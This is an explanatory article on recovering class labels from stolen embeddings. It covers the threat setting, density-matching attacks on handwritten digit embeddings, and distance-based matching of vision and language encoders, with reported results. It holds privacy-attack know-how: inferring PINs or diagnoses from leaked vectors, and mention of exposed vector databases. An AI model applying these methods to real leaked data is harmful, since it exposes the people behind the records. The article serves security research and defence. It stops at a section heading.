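# Recovering the labels of stolen embeddings by aligning them with a labelled reference set

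## Stolen embeddings without labels: what the attacker has and lacks

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, computes to represent one input, such as a drawing, a voice recording or a text. The list is usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long, and it gives the coordinates of a point in a vector space called the encoder's latent space. Training arranges the points so that similar inputs are close together, which lets a computer search a large collection of documents, or judge whether two samples of handwriting come from the same person, by measuring distances.

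Organisations store large numbers of embeddings for these purposes, and thieves sometimes get hold of them. In a label recovery attack, the attacker has only the stolen vectors, called the victim set, without the original data, the labels or any way to use the encoder that produced them. The attacker wants to know the class of the item behind each vector, such as which digit a person drew or which disease a record describes. To find out, the attacker builds a reference set by embedding their own labelled data with an encoder they control. If they can work out how the two sets correspond, they can transfer the labels from the reference set to the victim set. Unpaired alignment means finding this correspondence from the shapes of the two sets alone, without any input whose embedding is known in both spaces.

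### What a label gives away

Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2020), in *BioTouchPass2*, proposed that people draw each character of a password on the touchscreen instead of typing it, so that the system can check their handwriting as well as the password. One intended use was the six- to eight-character code that a bank sends to confirm a card payment. Suppose such a system stores one embedding per drawn character. A person can't tell that an embedding represents a 7 by looking at its several hundred decimals. But if the store holds the characters of a four-digit PIN in order, an attacker who recovers their labels has the PIN. If it holds only the samples each user gave at registration, one of every digit, the attacker can't learn a secret code from the labels, though a forger can use them to find the right vector to work from when the login requires a 7. Thebaud, Le Lan and Larcher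 (2024), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics*, studied the next step, in which the attacker turns stolen embeddings back into drawings or speech that will fool the system.

When the embeddings come from text, the label itself can be the secret. A hospital with a search tool for its patient notes may store one vector per note, and linking "diabetes" to a patient's number discloses private information even if none of the note's text leaks. Deducing a property of the hidden input from its embedding is called attribute inference. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested it on patient records with a vocabulary of 2,673 disease descriptions. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from one encoder's space into another's.

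*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) lists vector databases, memory caches, traffic between services and compromised storage as routes by which vectors leak. The security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 databases running Chroma, an open-source vector store, open to the internet in April 2025, and 406 of them returned data to anyone who queried them. Most of those held little more than experiments. ITPro's *Enterprises beware, your LLM servers could be exposing sensitive data* describes about 30 exposed servers with corporate or private data, one of which held patient information for a medical chatbot. Requiring a login may not be enough to protect a server, because ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) reports a flaw that lets an outsider run code on an exposed Chroma server without logging in.

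These cases are somewhat weaker evidence for the importance of label recovery, because Chroma commonly stores the text next to the vectors and an intruder can often just read it. Label recovery matters when the attacker gets only the vectors, as can happen with biometric templates, caches, or a store whose operator encrypts the text but leaves the embeddings unencrypted, assuming they are only numbers.

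### Why the attacker's own classifier fails

A classifier trained on the reference set learns where each class lies in the reference encoder's space. It fails on the victim set because separately trained encoders use different coordinates, even when they have learned much the same thing. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of two image networks that have both learned to recognise a fluffy Persian cat. One maps the cat to a 512-dimensional vector that begins 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other maps it to a 2,048-dimensional vector that begins −0.47, 0.65, −0.23.

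The difference arises even between two trainings of one network. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, took an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and trained it several times from scratch on the same handwritten digits. It compressed each digit to two numbers, so the whole latent space could be plotted on a page. The digits formed similar patterns each time, with roughly the same distances between them, but in different positions and orientations. Training rewards the network for keeping similar inputs together and rebuilding them well, and it does both equally well if the whole pattern is rotated and the next layer is adjusted to match. The orientation depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data.

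Moschella and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one pretrained text encoder's embeddings failed almost completely on another's. On DBpedia, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries by type, the weighted F1 score (which combines precision and recall over the classes) fell from 98.62 to 6.96. On TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, it fell from 91.70 to 21.49. Thebaud and colleagues found a similar drop with handwritten digits. They used a decoder to redraw digits from embeddings, and a classifier to read the results. The classifier read 78.51% of the digits correctly when the embeddings came from the space the decoder was trained on, but only 9.45% when they came unchanged from the victim encoder, which is about chance for ten equally common digits.

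Vectors from different encoders can sometimes be matched without translation, and an attacker would check for this first. Many text encoders start from the same pretrained language model, called their backbone, and further training may not move them far apart. Jha and colleagues compared GTE and E5, which are both built on the language model BERT. Without translation, a text's GTE vector was closest to the E5 vector of the same text practically every time, among 8,192 candidates. This practically never happened between GTE and GTR, which is built on a different model called T5. The average cosine similarity between the GTE and GTR vectors of the same text was 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

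The attacker may be able to recover the labels because two models can give the same items very different coordinates but similar relative distances. Moschella and colleagues found that about 20,000 English words had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 between their FastText and Word2Vec vectors. When they instead represented each word by its similarities to 300 anchor words, the average rose to 0.86, so the two spaces had much the same structure. But this method needs anchor words whose vectors are known in both spaces, and an attacker with only unlabelled vectors has none.

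The hidden relation may also be more complicated than a rotation. *DuoJEPA* (2026) reports that two independently trained encoders of satellite images shared structure well above chance, but that a rotation aligned them far less closely than it aligned encoders trained together.

### Levels of access

The difficulty of label recovery depends mostly on the attacker's access to the victim's encoder. An attacker is in the strongest position with labelled embeddings from the same encoder, because these share a latent space with the stolen embeddings and need no alignment. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes attribute inference in this setting. The attacker has full access to the model, passes a dataset with known attributes through it, and trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings.

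An attacker who can only query the encoder is hardly worse off. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* assumes query access because any commercial embedding service allows it. The attacker submits their own labelled texts and gets back labelled vectors in the victim's space, which puts them in the strongest position for the price of the queries.

An attacker who can't query the encoder can still be helped by a few paired examples, which are inputs whose embeddings are known in both spaces. One might be an email that the attacker once sent to the victim and can now match to its vector. With enough pairs, the attacker can calculate a map from one space to the other. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) tabulates six attacks that rebuild text from embeddings, and all six need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs.

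Without the pairs, the attacker may still know the encoder's architecture but not its trained weights. Thebaud and colleagues assume this in their attack without queries. The attacker trains a network of the same design on other people's handwriting or speech, which produces an embedding space similar to the stolen one but in an unknown orientation. An attacker who has only the vectors is in the weakest position. Jha and colleagues assume that the encoder's design and training data are unknown, and that the attacker knows only that the hidden items are, say, English texts. Unpaired label recovery applies to both of these cases.

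A real attacker may be able to identify the hidden encoder by querying the search system built on it, as Raelijohn and colleagues showed. The attacker compares the documents returned with those that each candidate encoder would have retrieved. With 13 open-source candidates and three documents per answer, queries made of random letters were enough to identify the right one. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) presents a similar technique and concludes that keeping the embedding model secret adds little security. If the identified encoder is public, the attacker can download it and embed their own labelled data with it, without needing alignment.

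That route works only if the system still answers queries and the encoder is on the attacker's list. Raelijohn and colleagues also assume that the documents are public. The route fails if a bank trained the encoder in-house on its customers' handwriting, or if the attacker has only an old backup, which can't be queried. The attacker then has to use a substitute encoder. In the tests in *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026), attackers who used an encoder other than the victim's generally inferred less, although the loss was smaller when the attacking model was a transformer, the design behind current language models.

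### The task stated formally

Let the victim set be the stolen embeddings u₁, …, uₙ, with uᵢ = f(xᵢ). The attacker sees the vectors uᵢ but knows neither the encoder f nor the inputs xᵢ. The attacker also has a labelled reference set of pairs (v₁, y₁), …, (vₘ, yₘ), with vⱼ = g(zⱼ). Here g is the attacker's encoder, zⱼ is an input the attacker owns, and yⱼ is the label of zⱼ, one of K classes. The attacker's task is to infer a label ŷᵢ for every uᵢ.

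Each pair (vⱼ, yⱼ) links a vector in the attacker's own space to its label, but the attacker has no pairs linking a uᵢ to a vⱼ. The people who wrote the stolen digits need not appear in the reference set, the two sets can differ in size, and their vectors can differ in length. The attacker must assume that the hidden items fall into roughly the classes that the reference set covers, because with a reference set of digits, even a stolen letter Q would be labelled as a digit.

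One way to solve the task is to find a map T from the victim's space to the attacker's and then apply an ordinary classifier h, so that ŷᵢ = h(T(uᵢ)). The other is to sort the victim vectors into K clusters and then decide which class each cluster is. This gives ŷᵢ = π(c(uᵢ)), where c(uᵢ) is the cluster of uᵢ and the assignment π matches clusters to classes one-to-one.

Clustering alone doesn't recover labels. A good algorithm may split stolen digit embeddings into ten clean groups, but the attacker will then know only that the vectors in each group represent the same digit, not which digit it is. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign the ten digits to the groups. A random assignment gets one group right on average, so if the digits are equally common, even perfect clusters give an expected accuracy of 10%, the same as guessing without clusters.

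The attacker has to infer the labels from the geometry of the embeddings. Each class has a centre, an extent and a shape, and lies nearer to some classes than to others. If the 7s spread widely and lie close to the 1s in the attacker's space, a cluster that does the same in the victim's space is a candidate for the 7s. *Unsupervised labelling of stolen handwritten digit embeddings with density matching* labels its clusters in roughly this way. If all ten classes were identical round clouds at equal distances from one another, all 3.6 million possible assignments would fit equally well.

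### Measuring success

Researchers who test such an attack know the true labels, so they can measure its accuracy, which is the share of victim items for which ŷᵢ is right. Accuracy is meaningful only when compared with guessing, which achieves 1/K when the K classes are equally common and more when they are not. If 90% of the records in a clinic's store concern one condition and the rest concern another, always naming the more common condition scores 90%, and guessing at random in proportion to class frequency scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. *Semantic Alignment of EEG and Text* (2026), a study that tries to decode imagined speech from brain recordings, uses proportional guessing as its baseline, which is fairer than 1/K.

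Researchers often report top-k accuracy when there are thousands of possible labels or when an item can have several correct ones. The attacker ranks all the labels for each item, and top-k accuracy is the share of items with at least one correct label among the k highest-ranked. When k = 1 and each item has a single correct label, this is ordinary accuracy. Jha and colleagues rank labels by cosine similarity to the translated vector, using k = 1 for tweets with 19 possible topics and k = 10 for the patient records.

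Top-10 accuracy on patient records is a lenient measure. If a record had one correct description out of 2,673, ten random guesses would include it 0.37% of the time. With twenty correct descriptions, the figure is about 7%, and guessing only common diseases would do better. In the experiments of Jha and colleagues, untranslated victim vectors from encoders with a different backbone scored between 3% and 20%. A result of 25% therefore shows some leakage, but much less than a comparison with 0.37% would suggest. Even when given the true embedding in the attacker's own space, the same ranking method got only 24% to 34% of the tweet topics right, so a low score on tweets can be due mainly to the classifier rather than the alignment.

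Errors also occur in groups when the attack labels whole clusters. If it swaps the labels of the fours and the nines, every four and every nine is mislabelled, which lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points if the ten digits are equally common. An average accuracy of 80% over many runs could mean that every run made one such swap, or that four runs in five were perfect and the fifth got every label wrong. The attacker has no true labels to check against, so they cannot tell from the inferred labels how accurate a run was and have to judge by how well the stolen embeddings fit the reference set.

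## Naming clusters of stolen handwritten digits

*Unsupervised labelling of stolen handwritten digit embeddings with density matching* (2020) seems to be the earliest account of label recovery from stolen embeddings. Thebaud, Le Lan and Larcher presented it at a workshop on security in machine learning. Their French companion paper for CAID, a conference on AI in defence, *Étiquetage non supervisé de représentations de chiffres manuscrits volées* (2020), describes the method in more detail. The attack sorts the stolen vectors into ten clusters, tries assignments of digits to clusters, and picks the assignment that makes the victim set and the reference set overlap best. It labelled all ten clusters correctly in each of 100 runs.

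### The theft and the comparison set

The stolen embeddings in this scenario come from a system that recognises people by how they draw digits on a touchscreen. The attacker knows that the hidden items are digits and that the encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time. This suits touchscreen drawings, which are recorded as a series of points. The attacker produces the reference set with an LSTM of the same design, trained on other people's digits.

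To simulate the theft, the researchers took 16,350 drawings by 310 people from two collections made in Madrid, split equally among the ten digits. They divided the people at random into four groups. One group's drawings trained the victim's encoder, and another's became the stolen embeddings. A third group's drawings trained the attacker's encoder, and the fourth's became the labelled reference set, so the victim and the attacker had no drawings by the same person. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 different divisions, training a new pair of encoders each time. Each victim set and each reference set held between 3,450 and 4,560 embeddings.

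Both encoders were trained to classify digits. Each produced 64 numbers per drawing, and a final layer turned these into probabilities for the ten digits. Training stopped once the network correctly classified at least 96% of a set of held-out drawings, and the embeddings used in the attack came from that same set. This set-up favours the attacker because training on digit labels pulls drawings of the same digit together in the latent space and pushes different digits apart. The stopping rule also ensured that the digits in the stolen set were easy to tell apart. An encoder trained only to distinguish writers would be much less likely to group its embeddings by digit.

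### From clusters to a trial rotation

The attacker first scales and centres the embeddings of both sets, then shortens them from 64 numbers to ten with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The attacker then sorts the victim set into ten clusters with k-means, which places ten centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The reference set needs no clustering because the attacker knows its labels.

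The method assumes that a rotation relates the two spaces. The French paper supports this assumption by citing a 2013 finding that a linear map describes the relation between two spaces of word embeddings well, and by arguing that the map should be a rotation when the vectors are centred and of equal length. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

If the attacker knew which cluster was which digit, they could get the rotation from Procrustes analysis, a calculation that finds the rotation that best maps one set of points onto another when the pairs are known. Write aᵢ for the centre of victim cluster i, bₖ for the centre of reference class k, and π for an assignment of digits to clusters. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation W that minimises

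Σᵢ ‖aᵢW − b₍π(i)₎‖²

The attacker doesn't know π, but can guess one, compute its rotation and see how well the two sets overlap. A rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so if the attacker mistakenly pairs the 1s with the 4s, and the 1s are at different distances from the other digits than the 4s are, no rotation will line up all ten centres.

Ten centres are barely enough for this calculation. Because the data are centred and the digits are equally common, the centres average to roughly zero and span only nine directions. In a ten-dimensional space, one direction remains, and the other nine determine it once mirror images are ruled out. Thebaud and colleagues later used the same step on embeddings of 512 numbers and described it as computationally unstable, as one would expect when ten points leave some 500 directions undetermined.

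### The density-matching score

The attacker judges a trial rotation by comparing the full distributions, including how widely each class spreads and in which directions. They describe each set with a Gaussian mixture model, which represents a cloud of points as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, shape and weight. The attacker chooses the number of Gaussians with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The number doesn't have to be ten, because the mixture can use two Gaussians for the 7s if, for example, some people draw them with a crossbar and others without.

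Thebaud and colleagues restated the score with formulas in 2024. Suppose the mixture for the reference set has Gaussians with weights pₖ, centres μₖ and covariance matrices Cₖ, which describe their extent and shape. After rotation, a victim vector u becomes uW. In d dimensions, the log density of one Gaussian at that point is

log N(uW; μₖ, Cₖ) = −½ [d log 2π + log |Cₖ| + (uW − μₖ) Cₖ⁻¹ (uW − μₖ)ᵀ]

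The last term measures the distance from the vector to the Gaussian's centre, counted in units of the Gaussian's own spread. A given gap therefore costs more in a direction in which the class is narrow than in one in which it is wide. The density of the whole mixture is the weighted sum over its Gaussians, and the score is the average of its logarithm over the n victim vectors:

Score(victim → reference) = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ pₖ N(uᵢW; μₖ, Cₖ)

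The score is high if most of the rotated vectors land where the reference set is dense. Vectors that land in empty regions lower it sharply. The formula uses no labels from the victim set, so the attacker can compute it.

Because a rotation is easy to reverse, the attacker can also rotate the reference vectors into the victim's space and score them against a mixture fitted to the victim set. The method takes the higher of the two scores, which, according to the French paper, uses the best case each time. The victim-to-reference score penalises victim vectors that land in the wrong place, but not regions of the reference distribution that no victim vector reaches. The reference-to-victim score would reveal those gaps, but taking the higher score can hide them. Adding the two scores would require a good fit in both directions.

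### Searching the assignments

Each of the 3,628,800 possible assignments needs its own rotation and a score over thousands of vectors. The researchers scored all of them for one example, and the correct assignment ranked third. That rank is far too high to be luck, but an attacker who took the top-scoring assignment would have chosen wrongly. The researchers decided to shortlist the 20 best assignments for closer examination, and to find them with a genetic algorithm instead of scoring every possibility.

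A genetic algorithm searches by trial and selection. Here each candidate, called a chromosome, is one complete assignment of digits to clusters. The search usually starts with a batch of random candidates, scores them, and builds the next batch from the best. It changes some candidates slightly, for instance by swapping the digits of two clusters. It also combines pairs, copying some matches from one candidate and filling in the rest from the other so that every digit still appears once. After many rounds, most candidates in the batch score highly, although the search has examined only a small part of the possible assignments.

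The search works only if partly correct assignments tend to score better than random ones. This seems to hold for the digits. The French paper lists ten shortlisted assignments from one run, which name an average of seven of the ten clusters correctly, compared with one for a random assignment. All ten name the 3s and the 9s correctly.

With ten classes, the genetic algorithm saves time but isn't essential, as the full enumeration showed. The 26 letters of the alphabet would have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible assignments, too many to enumerate. The attack would then depend on the genetic algorithm finding the right region, and there would be no way to check the result by brute force.

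The correct assignment had the best score in 62 of the 100 runs. In the other 38, it was lower on the shortlist of 20, and in one of those it was last.

### Fine-tuning the shortlist

The scores at this stage are rough because the attacker computes each rotation from only the ten cluster centres, without using the thousands of vectors around them. The attacker therefore adjusts each of the 20 rotations to fit all the vectors, using Adam, a standard optimisation method that changes the entries of W in small steps. After 200 passes, the attacker scores the rotations again and chooses the best.

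If W were unconstrained, the optimiser could get an excellent score by shrinking all the victim vectors onto the densest point of the reference mixture, which would reveal nothing about their labels. Two penalties prevent this by keeping W close to a rotation. The first, |log det W|, is zero when W leaves volumes unchanged. The second, ‖u − WᵀWu‖², is computed over the victim vectors and is zero when W preserves their lengths and angles. A reflection would also preserve lengths and angles, but its determinant is −1, and the first penalty is zero only when the determinant is +1. The optimiser minimises the unweighted sum of the two penalties and the negative of the density-matching score.

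This step adapts a word-translation method from *Density Matching for Bilingual Word Embedding* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which models each language as a Gaussian mixture with one Gaussian centred on each word's embedding. The method learns linear maps in both directions that make the two densities match. To keep the maps close to rotations, it penalises them when an embedding mapped to the other language and back does not return to its starting point.

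Zhou and colleagues also had clues that the digit attacker lacks. They matched words with similar frequency ranks, whereas the digits in this experiment were all equally common. They also gave their model the words spelled identically in both languages, because these noisy clues kept it from settling on a poor solution. The digit attacker has no shared words, so the shortlist fills that role by providing 20 starting points, only one of which has to be right.

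The table shows the effect of fine-tuning on the five candidates that scored best afterwards, in the run for which the French paper gives scores. Higher scores are better in the table; the paper prints them with the sign reversed. Scores can be above zero because they are logarithms of densities, which can exceed 1.

| Error in the assignment | Clusters named correctly | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
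|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.310 | 3 | 5.914 | 1 |
| 5, 6 and 8 mixed up | 7 | 0.559 | 9 | 5.827 | 2 |
| 0 and 8, 4 and 7, 5 and 6 swapped | 4 | 0.937 | 6 | 5.770 | 3 |
| 0 and 8, 5 and 6 swapped | 6 | 1.360 | 2 | 5.603 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 swapped | 8 | 1.465 | 1 | 5.602 | 5 |

Without fine-tuning, the attacker in this run would have swapped the 1s and the 4s and named the other eight clusters correctly. So in the 38 runs where the correct assignment didn't come first, the attacker may still have named most of the clusters correctly, even before fine-tuning.

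After fine-tuning, the correct assignment scored only 0.087 higher than the runner-up, so the typical density at a vector was about 9% higher. The third-place candidate was only slightly further behind, even though it had six of the ten clusters wrong. A real attacker therefore couldn't conclude from a good score alone that most of the labels were right. They would do better to look at the gap between the leading candidates and at which digits those candidates assign to different clusters.

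### What 100 correct runs establish

After fine-tuning, the correct assignment ranked first in all 100 runs. Chance can't explain that, so the stolen vectors carry enough geometric information to identify the digits under these conditions. The exact success rate is less certain. Even 100 successes in 100 independent runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and these runs were not fully independent because they reshuffled the same 310 people.

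The result also concerns clusters, not individual drawings. A run counted as correct if every cluster got the right digit, even though a 4 that k-means had placed among the 9s would still be labelled 9. The French paper doesn't give the share of individual vectors with the right label. That share was probably high, since the encoders classified at least 96% of the drawings correctly, but k-means, which doesn't use labels, may separate the digits less accurately than the encoder's own final layer.

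A bigger reservation is that the two sides had so much in common. The attacker's encoder had the same design as the victim's and was trained on the same task, with digits from the same two collections. The writers were therefore different people working under the same conditions. Every digit was equally common in both sets, and the attacker knew that there were exactly ten classes. In a real theft, the company's customers might use different phones or come from a country where people write their 1s and 7s differently. The method relies on the shapes of the classes, which could then differ between the two sets.

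The experiment is strong evidence that removing the labels doesn't anonymise embeddings of this kind, but it provides little evidence about other kinds. The French paper leaves larger numbers of classes, unknown architectures and other biometrics to future work. More classes would be the hardest of these for the search, because the number of possible assignments grows so quickly and more pairs of classes are likely to have similar shapes. An unknown architecture would test the assumption of a rotation. All 100 runs used ten digits and a single network design, so they don't show how either change would affect the success rate.

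### From labels to drawings

Thebaud, Le Lan and Larcher next used the labels to recover the handwriting itself in *Handwritten Digits Reconstruction from Unlabelled Embeddings* (2021). They trained an attack encoder on labelled drawings from outside the victim's system, together with a decoder that redraws digits point by point. At each step, the decoder produces a probability distribution for the pen's next position.

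The attacker uses Procrustes analysis and linear discriminant analysis to build an initial map from the stolen embeddings to the attack encoder's space. Linear discriminant analysis finds the directions that best separate labelled classes relative to the spread within each class. The stolen vectors have no labels, so the attacker must name their clusters before using it. Training then refines the initial map into the final one.

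The redrawn digits were much less useful for impersonating the writer than for reading what was written. Thebaud and colleagues report that the system under attack had an equal error rate of 20.18%, meaning it could be set to wrongly accept 20.18% of impostors and wrongly reject the same share of genuine users. At that setting, it accepted 21.07% of the drawings reconstructed without access to the victim's encoder, barely more than for ordinary impostors, and 87.48% when the attacker could query the encoder. The alignment seems to have preserved which digit a person drew but lost most of what was individual about their handwriting. The attack did somewhat better in a 2024 rerun with better encoders, with 23.61% accepted against an equal error rate of 12.72%, though a rotation found without any clusters did better still.

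Thebaud's doctoral work extended the attack to voices. Speech was harder to reconstruct because voice embeddings carry little of what the speaker said, according to *PhD defence, Thomas Thébaud* (2022), an announcement from LIUM, the computer science laboratory at Le Mans University. Thebaud used a voice conversion system, which changes the speaker in an existing recording, to produce speech that could fool a speaker recognition system. The method of naming clusters doesn't work for voices because a speaker recognition system groups its embeddings by person, and the attacker has no labelled reference class for a stranger's voice.

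## Matching classes by the distances between them

The digit attack computes a rotation that brings the two sets into one space before it tests an assignment. An attacker can skip this step by comparing the distances between classes within each set. If "cat" is nearer to "dog" than to "truck" in the attacker's space, it probably is in the victim's space too. A distance is a single number however long the vectors are, so the comparison works even if one encoder produces 64 numbers per item and the other 4,096. With enough classes, the pattern of distances may fit only one assignment.

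The main studies of this approach were designed to connect image models with language models, or to merge databases, without collecting many paired examples. They do not cover attacks, but connecting image and language models involves the same mathematical problem that the attacker faces, so the results give some idea of how well label recovery could work.

### An example with three classes

Suppose the reference set has classes A, B and C, and the distances between their centres are AB = 2, AC = 5 and BC = 6. The attacker has sorted the stolen vectors into clusters 1, 2 and 3. The distance between centres is 5.8 for clusters 1 and 2, 2.1 for clusters 1 and 3, and 5.1 for clusters 2 and 3. To score an assignment of classes to clusters, the attacker subtracts the distance between each pair of clusters from the distance between their assigned classes, then adds up the squared differences.

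The assignment 1 = B, 2 = C, 3 = A compares 5.8 with BC, 2.1 with AB and 5.1 with AC. It costs

(5.8 − 6)² + (2.1 − 2)² + (5.1 − 5)² = 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06

The next best matching, 1 = A, 2 = C, 3 = B, has a total of 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 1.46. The other four have totals of 18 or more, because each pairs the short distance between clusters 1 and 3 with one of the two long reference distances.

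The second-best assignment differs from the best only in swapping A and B. Only their distances to C, which are 5 and 6, distinguish these two classes. If those distances were equal, the two assignments would tie, as happens whenever the layout of the classes is symmetrical.

For any number of classes, write Dᵢⱼ for the distance between victim clusters i and j, and D′ₖₗ for the distance between reference classes k and l. The attacker looks for the assignment π that minimises

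Σ₍ᵢ﹤ⱼ₎ (Dᵢⱼ − D′₍π(i)π(j)₎)²

Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the scales of the two spaces compare. Each squared difference expands to D² + D′² − 2DD′. The first two terms have the same sum for every assignment, because a new assignment only reorders the reference distances, so the ranking depends only on the products. If the victim's encoder doubled every distance, all six sums of squared differences in the example would change, but 1 = B, 2 = C, 3 = A would still have the smallest.

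### Why the search gets out of hand

In an ordinary assignment problem, such as allocating workers to jobs, each match has its own score, and a computer can quickly find the combination with the highest total score for thousands of items. In the quadratic problem, how well the name "cat" fits cluster 1 depends on which cluster is named "dog", so the attacker can't judge any match separately from the rest.

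The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Trying every assignment is practical for ten classes, but twenty classes have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, which would take about 77 years to check at a billion per second. More classes also provide more evidence, since ten classes have 45 distances between them and thirty have 435. The correct assignment can therefore be easier to distinguish from the others with thirty classes than with ten, but much harder to find.

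A common way to simplify the search is to allow fractional matches. The attacker replaces π with a table T, in which Tᵢₖ is the amount of cluster i's weight that goes to class k, and minimises

Σᵢⱼ Σₖₗ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ

Each cluster must send out all its weight, and each class must receive its full share. Under these constraints, the formula's smallest possible value is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance (or its square, depending on the definition), which uses the distances within each of two point clouds to measure how differently the clouds are arranged. If each cluster must send all its weight to a single class, minimizing the formula is again the quadratic assignment problem.

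The soft version works for clouds of different sizes, and it lets a computer improve T in small steps instead of jumping between complete assignments. But finding the exact minimum is still NP-hard, and the small steps often end at a table that no small change improves, even though a very different table would match the distances much better.

### Matching photographs to words

*Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly* (Maniparambil et al., 2024) treats matching images to captions as a quadratic assignment problem. It looks for the order of the captions that maximises centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how well the similarities within one set of embeddings agree with those within another. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) applies the idea to whole classes and introduces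 a better solver.

Schnaus and colleagues averaged the image embeddings of each class's photographs, and the text embeddings of several phrases containing the class's name, to give each class one point in each space. As a first check, they paired images with their correct captions and then shuffled a growing share of the pairs. The agreement between the image distances and the caption distances fell steadily, so a partly correct matching tends to fit better than a random one. The same happened with untrained image networks and even with raw pixels, although the agreement was weaker. Some of the shared geometry therefore comes from the photographs themselves rather than from training. They suggest this is because photographs of related things often have similar colours, such as the green landscapes behind many animals.

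The main experiments covered 32 vision models and 27 language models. Among the vision models, DINO and DINOv2 were trained on unlabelled images, DeiT and ConvNeXt on labelled images, and CLIP on images with captions. For CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which have the same ten classes, the researchers computed the Gromov–Wasserstein objective for every assignment and chose the one with the lowest value. Most combinations of models did better than the 10% expected by chance, and a vision model's training method mattered more than its size.

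The table gives the share of classes matched correctly for three of the vision models with each of two language models, averaged over 20 runs that each used a random half of the images.

| Vision model | Language model | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 20.5% | 50.0% |
| CLIP | All-Roberta-large-v1 | 47.0% | 80.0% |
| DeiT | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 28.5% | 10.0% |
| DeiT | All-Roberta-large-v1 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
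| DINOv2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 69.5% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 | All-Roberta-large-v1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A better search wouldn't improve the low scores, because every score is for the optimal assignment, the one with the lowest possible objective value. On CINIC-10, the optimal assignment for DeiT and all-mpnet-base-v2 had an objective value of 0.27, with one of the ten classes labelled correctly. For DINOv2 and All-Roberta-large-v1, the value was 0.46 and all ten labels were correct. An attacker who tried several reference encoders therefore couldn't pick out the right labels by looking for the lowest value.

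A solver can still mislabel classes when the optimal assignment is correct. For DINOv2 and All-Roberta-large-v1 on CIFAR-10, the optimal assignment labels every class correctly, but a soft Gromov–Wasserstein solver got 33.5% of the classes right and FAQ, a popular approximate method, got 38.0%. Neither found the optimal assignment in any of the 20 runs.

Schnaus and colleagues' solver extends a 1998 algorithm by Hahn and Grant. It starts from the best assignment that quick methods find in 100 attempts. Then it takes each possible match in turn, say cluster 1 with "cat", and solves an ordinary assignment problem for the remaining clusters to find the least that this match could add to the total. It solves a further ordinary assignment problem to combine these minimums into a lower bound on the total for any complete assignment. The solver redistributes the remainder and repeats the process,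 which raises the bound. Each of the small problems also yields a complete assignment, and the solver keeps the one with the lowest total so far. If that total equals the bound, the assignment is provably the best.

One round for N classes requires solving N² + 1 ordinary assignment problems. Its running time grows as N⁵, so doubling the number of classes multiplies it by 32. The original algorithm also stores a penalty for every pair of possible matches, or N⁴ numbers in total. Schnaus and colleagues reduced this storage to the order of N³ by keeping the two tables of distances separate.

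They ran the solver on sets of 10 to 100 classes from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Accuracy was high for small sets and fell as the sets grew, and accurate matches were mostly limited to sets of fewer than 40 classes. In a test on CIFAR-100, the solver's assignments were provably optimal for up to 40 classes. At 100 classes, a wide gap remained between its best assignment and the bound.

A thief could expect worse results than these, because the researchers used, for each size, the ten sets of classes whose distances agreed best between the two spaces, and they needed the true correspondence to find them. A thief would have to match whatever classes the stolen embeddings contain, including any that the two encoders arrange differently. MCML (2026), the Munich research centre to which the three authors belong, warns in its summary of the work that fine-grained or abstract classes can make the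 alignment fail for this reason.

### A classifier without paired data

Schnaus and colleagues also built an image classifier that comes close to a label recovery attack. They set aside the CIFAR-10 labels, sorted the image embeddings into ten clusters with k-means, and matched the cluster centres to the text embeddings of the ten class names. They then gave each image the class name matched to its cluster. If this were an attack, the photographs would be the victim set and the reference set would consist only of words.

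The classifier labelled 51.1% of the images correctly with DINOv2 and All-Roberta-large-v1. The other five combinations of the models in the table scored between 26.8% and 45.4%, against 10% for guessing. The best combination had matched all ten classes using the true class averages, so finding the classes by clustering instead reduced its accuracy by almost half.

For DeiT and All-Roberta-large-v1, 84.6% of the images would have had the correct label if every cluster had been given the right name. With the names the solver chose, 45.4% did. Most of the errors therefore came from naming the clusters. The clustering contributed to these naming errors too, because the images in the wrong cluster, about 15% of the total, shifted the centres and changed the distances that the solver relied on.

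The digit attack labelled its clusters far more reliably, but its two encoders shared a design and were trained on the same task. A thief with stolen photograph embeddings would probably use labelled photographs as the reference set, and these should resemble the victim set more closely than words do. That might raise the accuracy well above 51%, but the study doesn't test this.

### From matched clusters to single items

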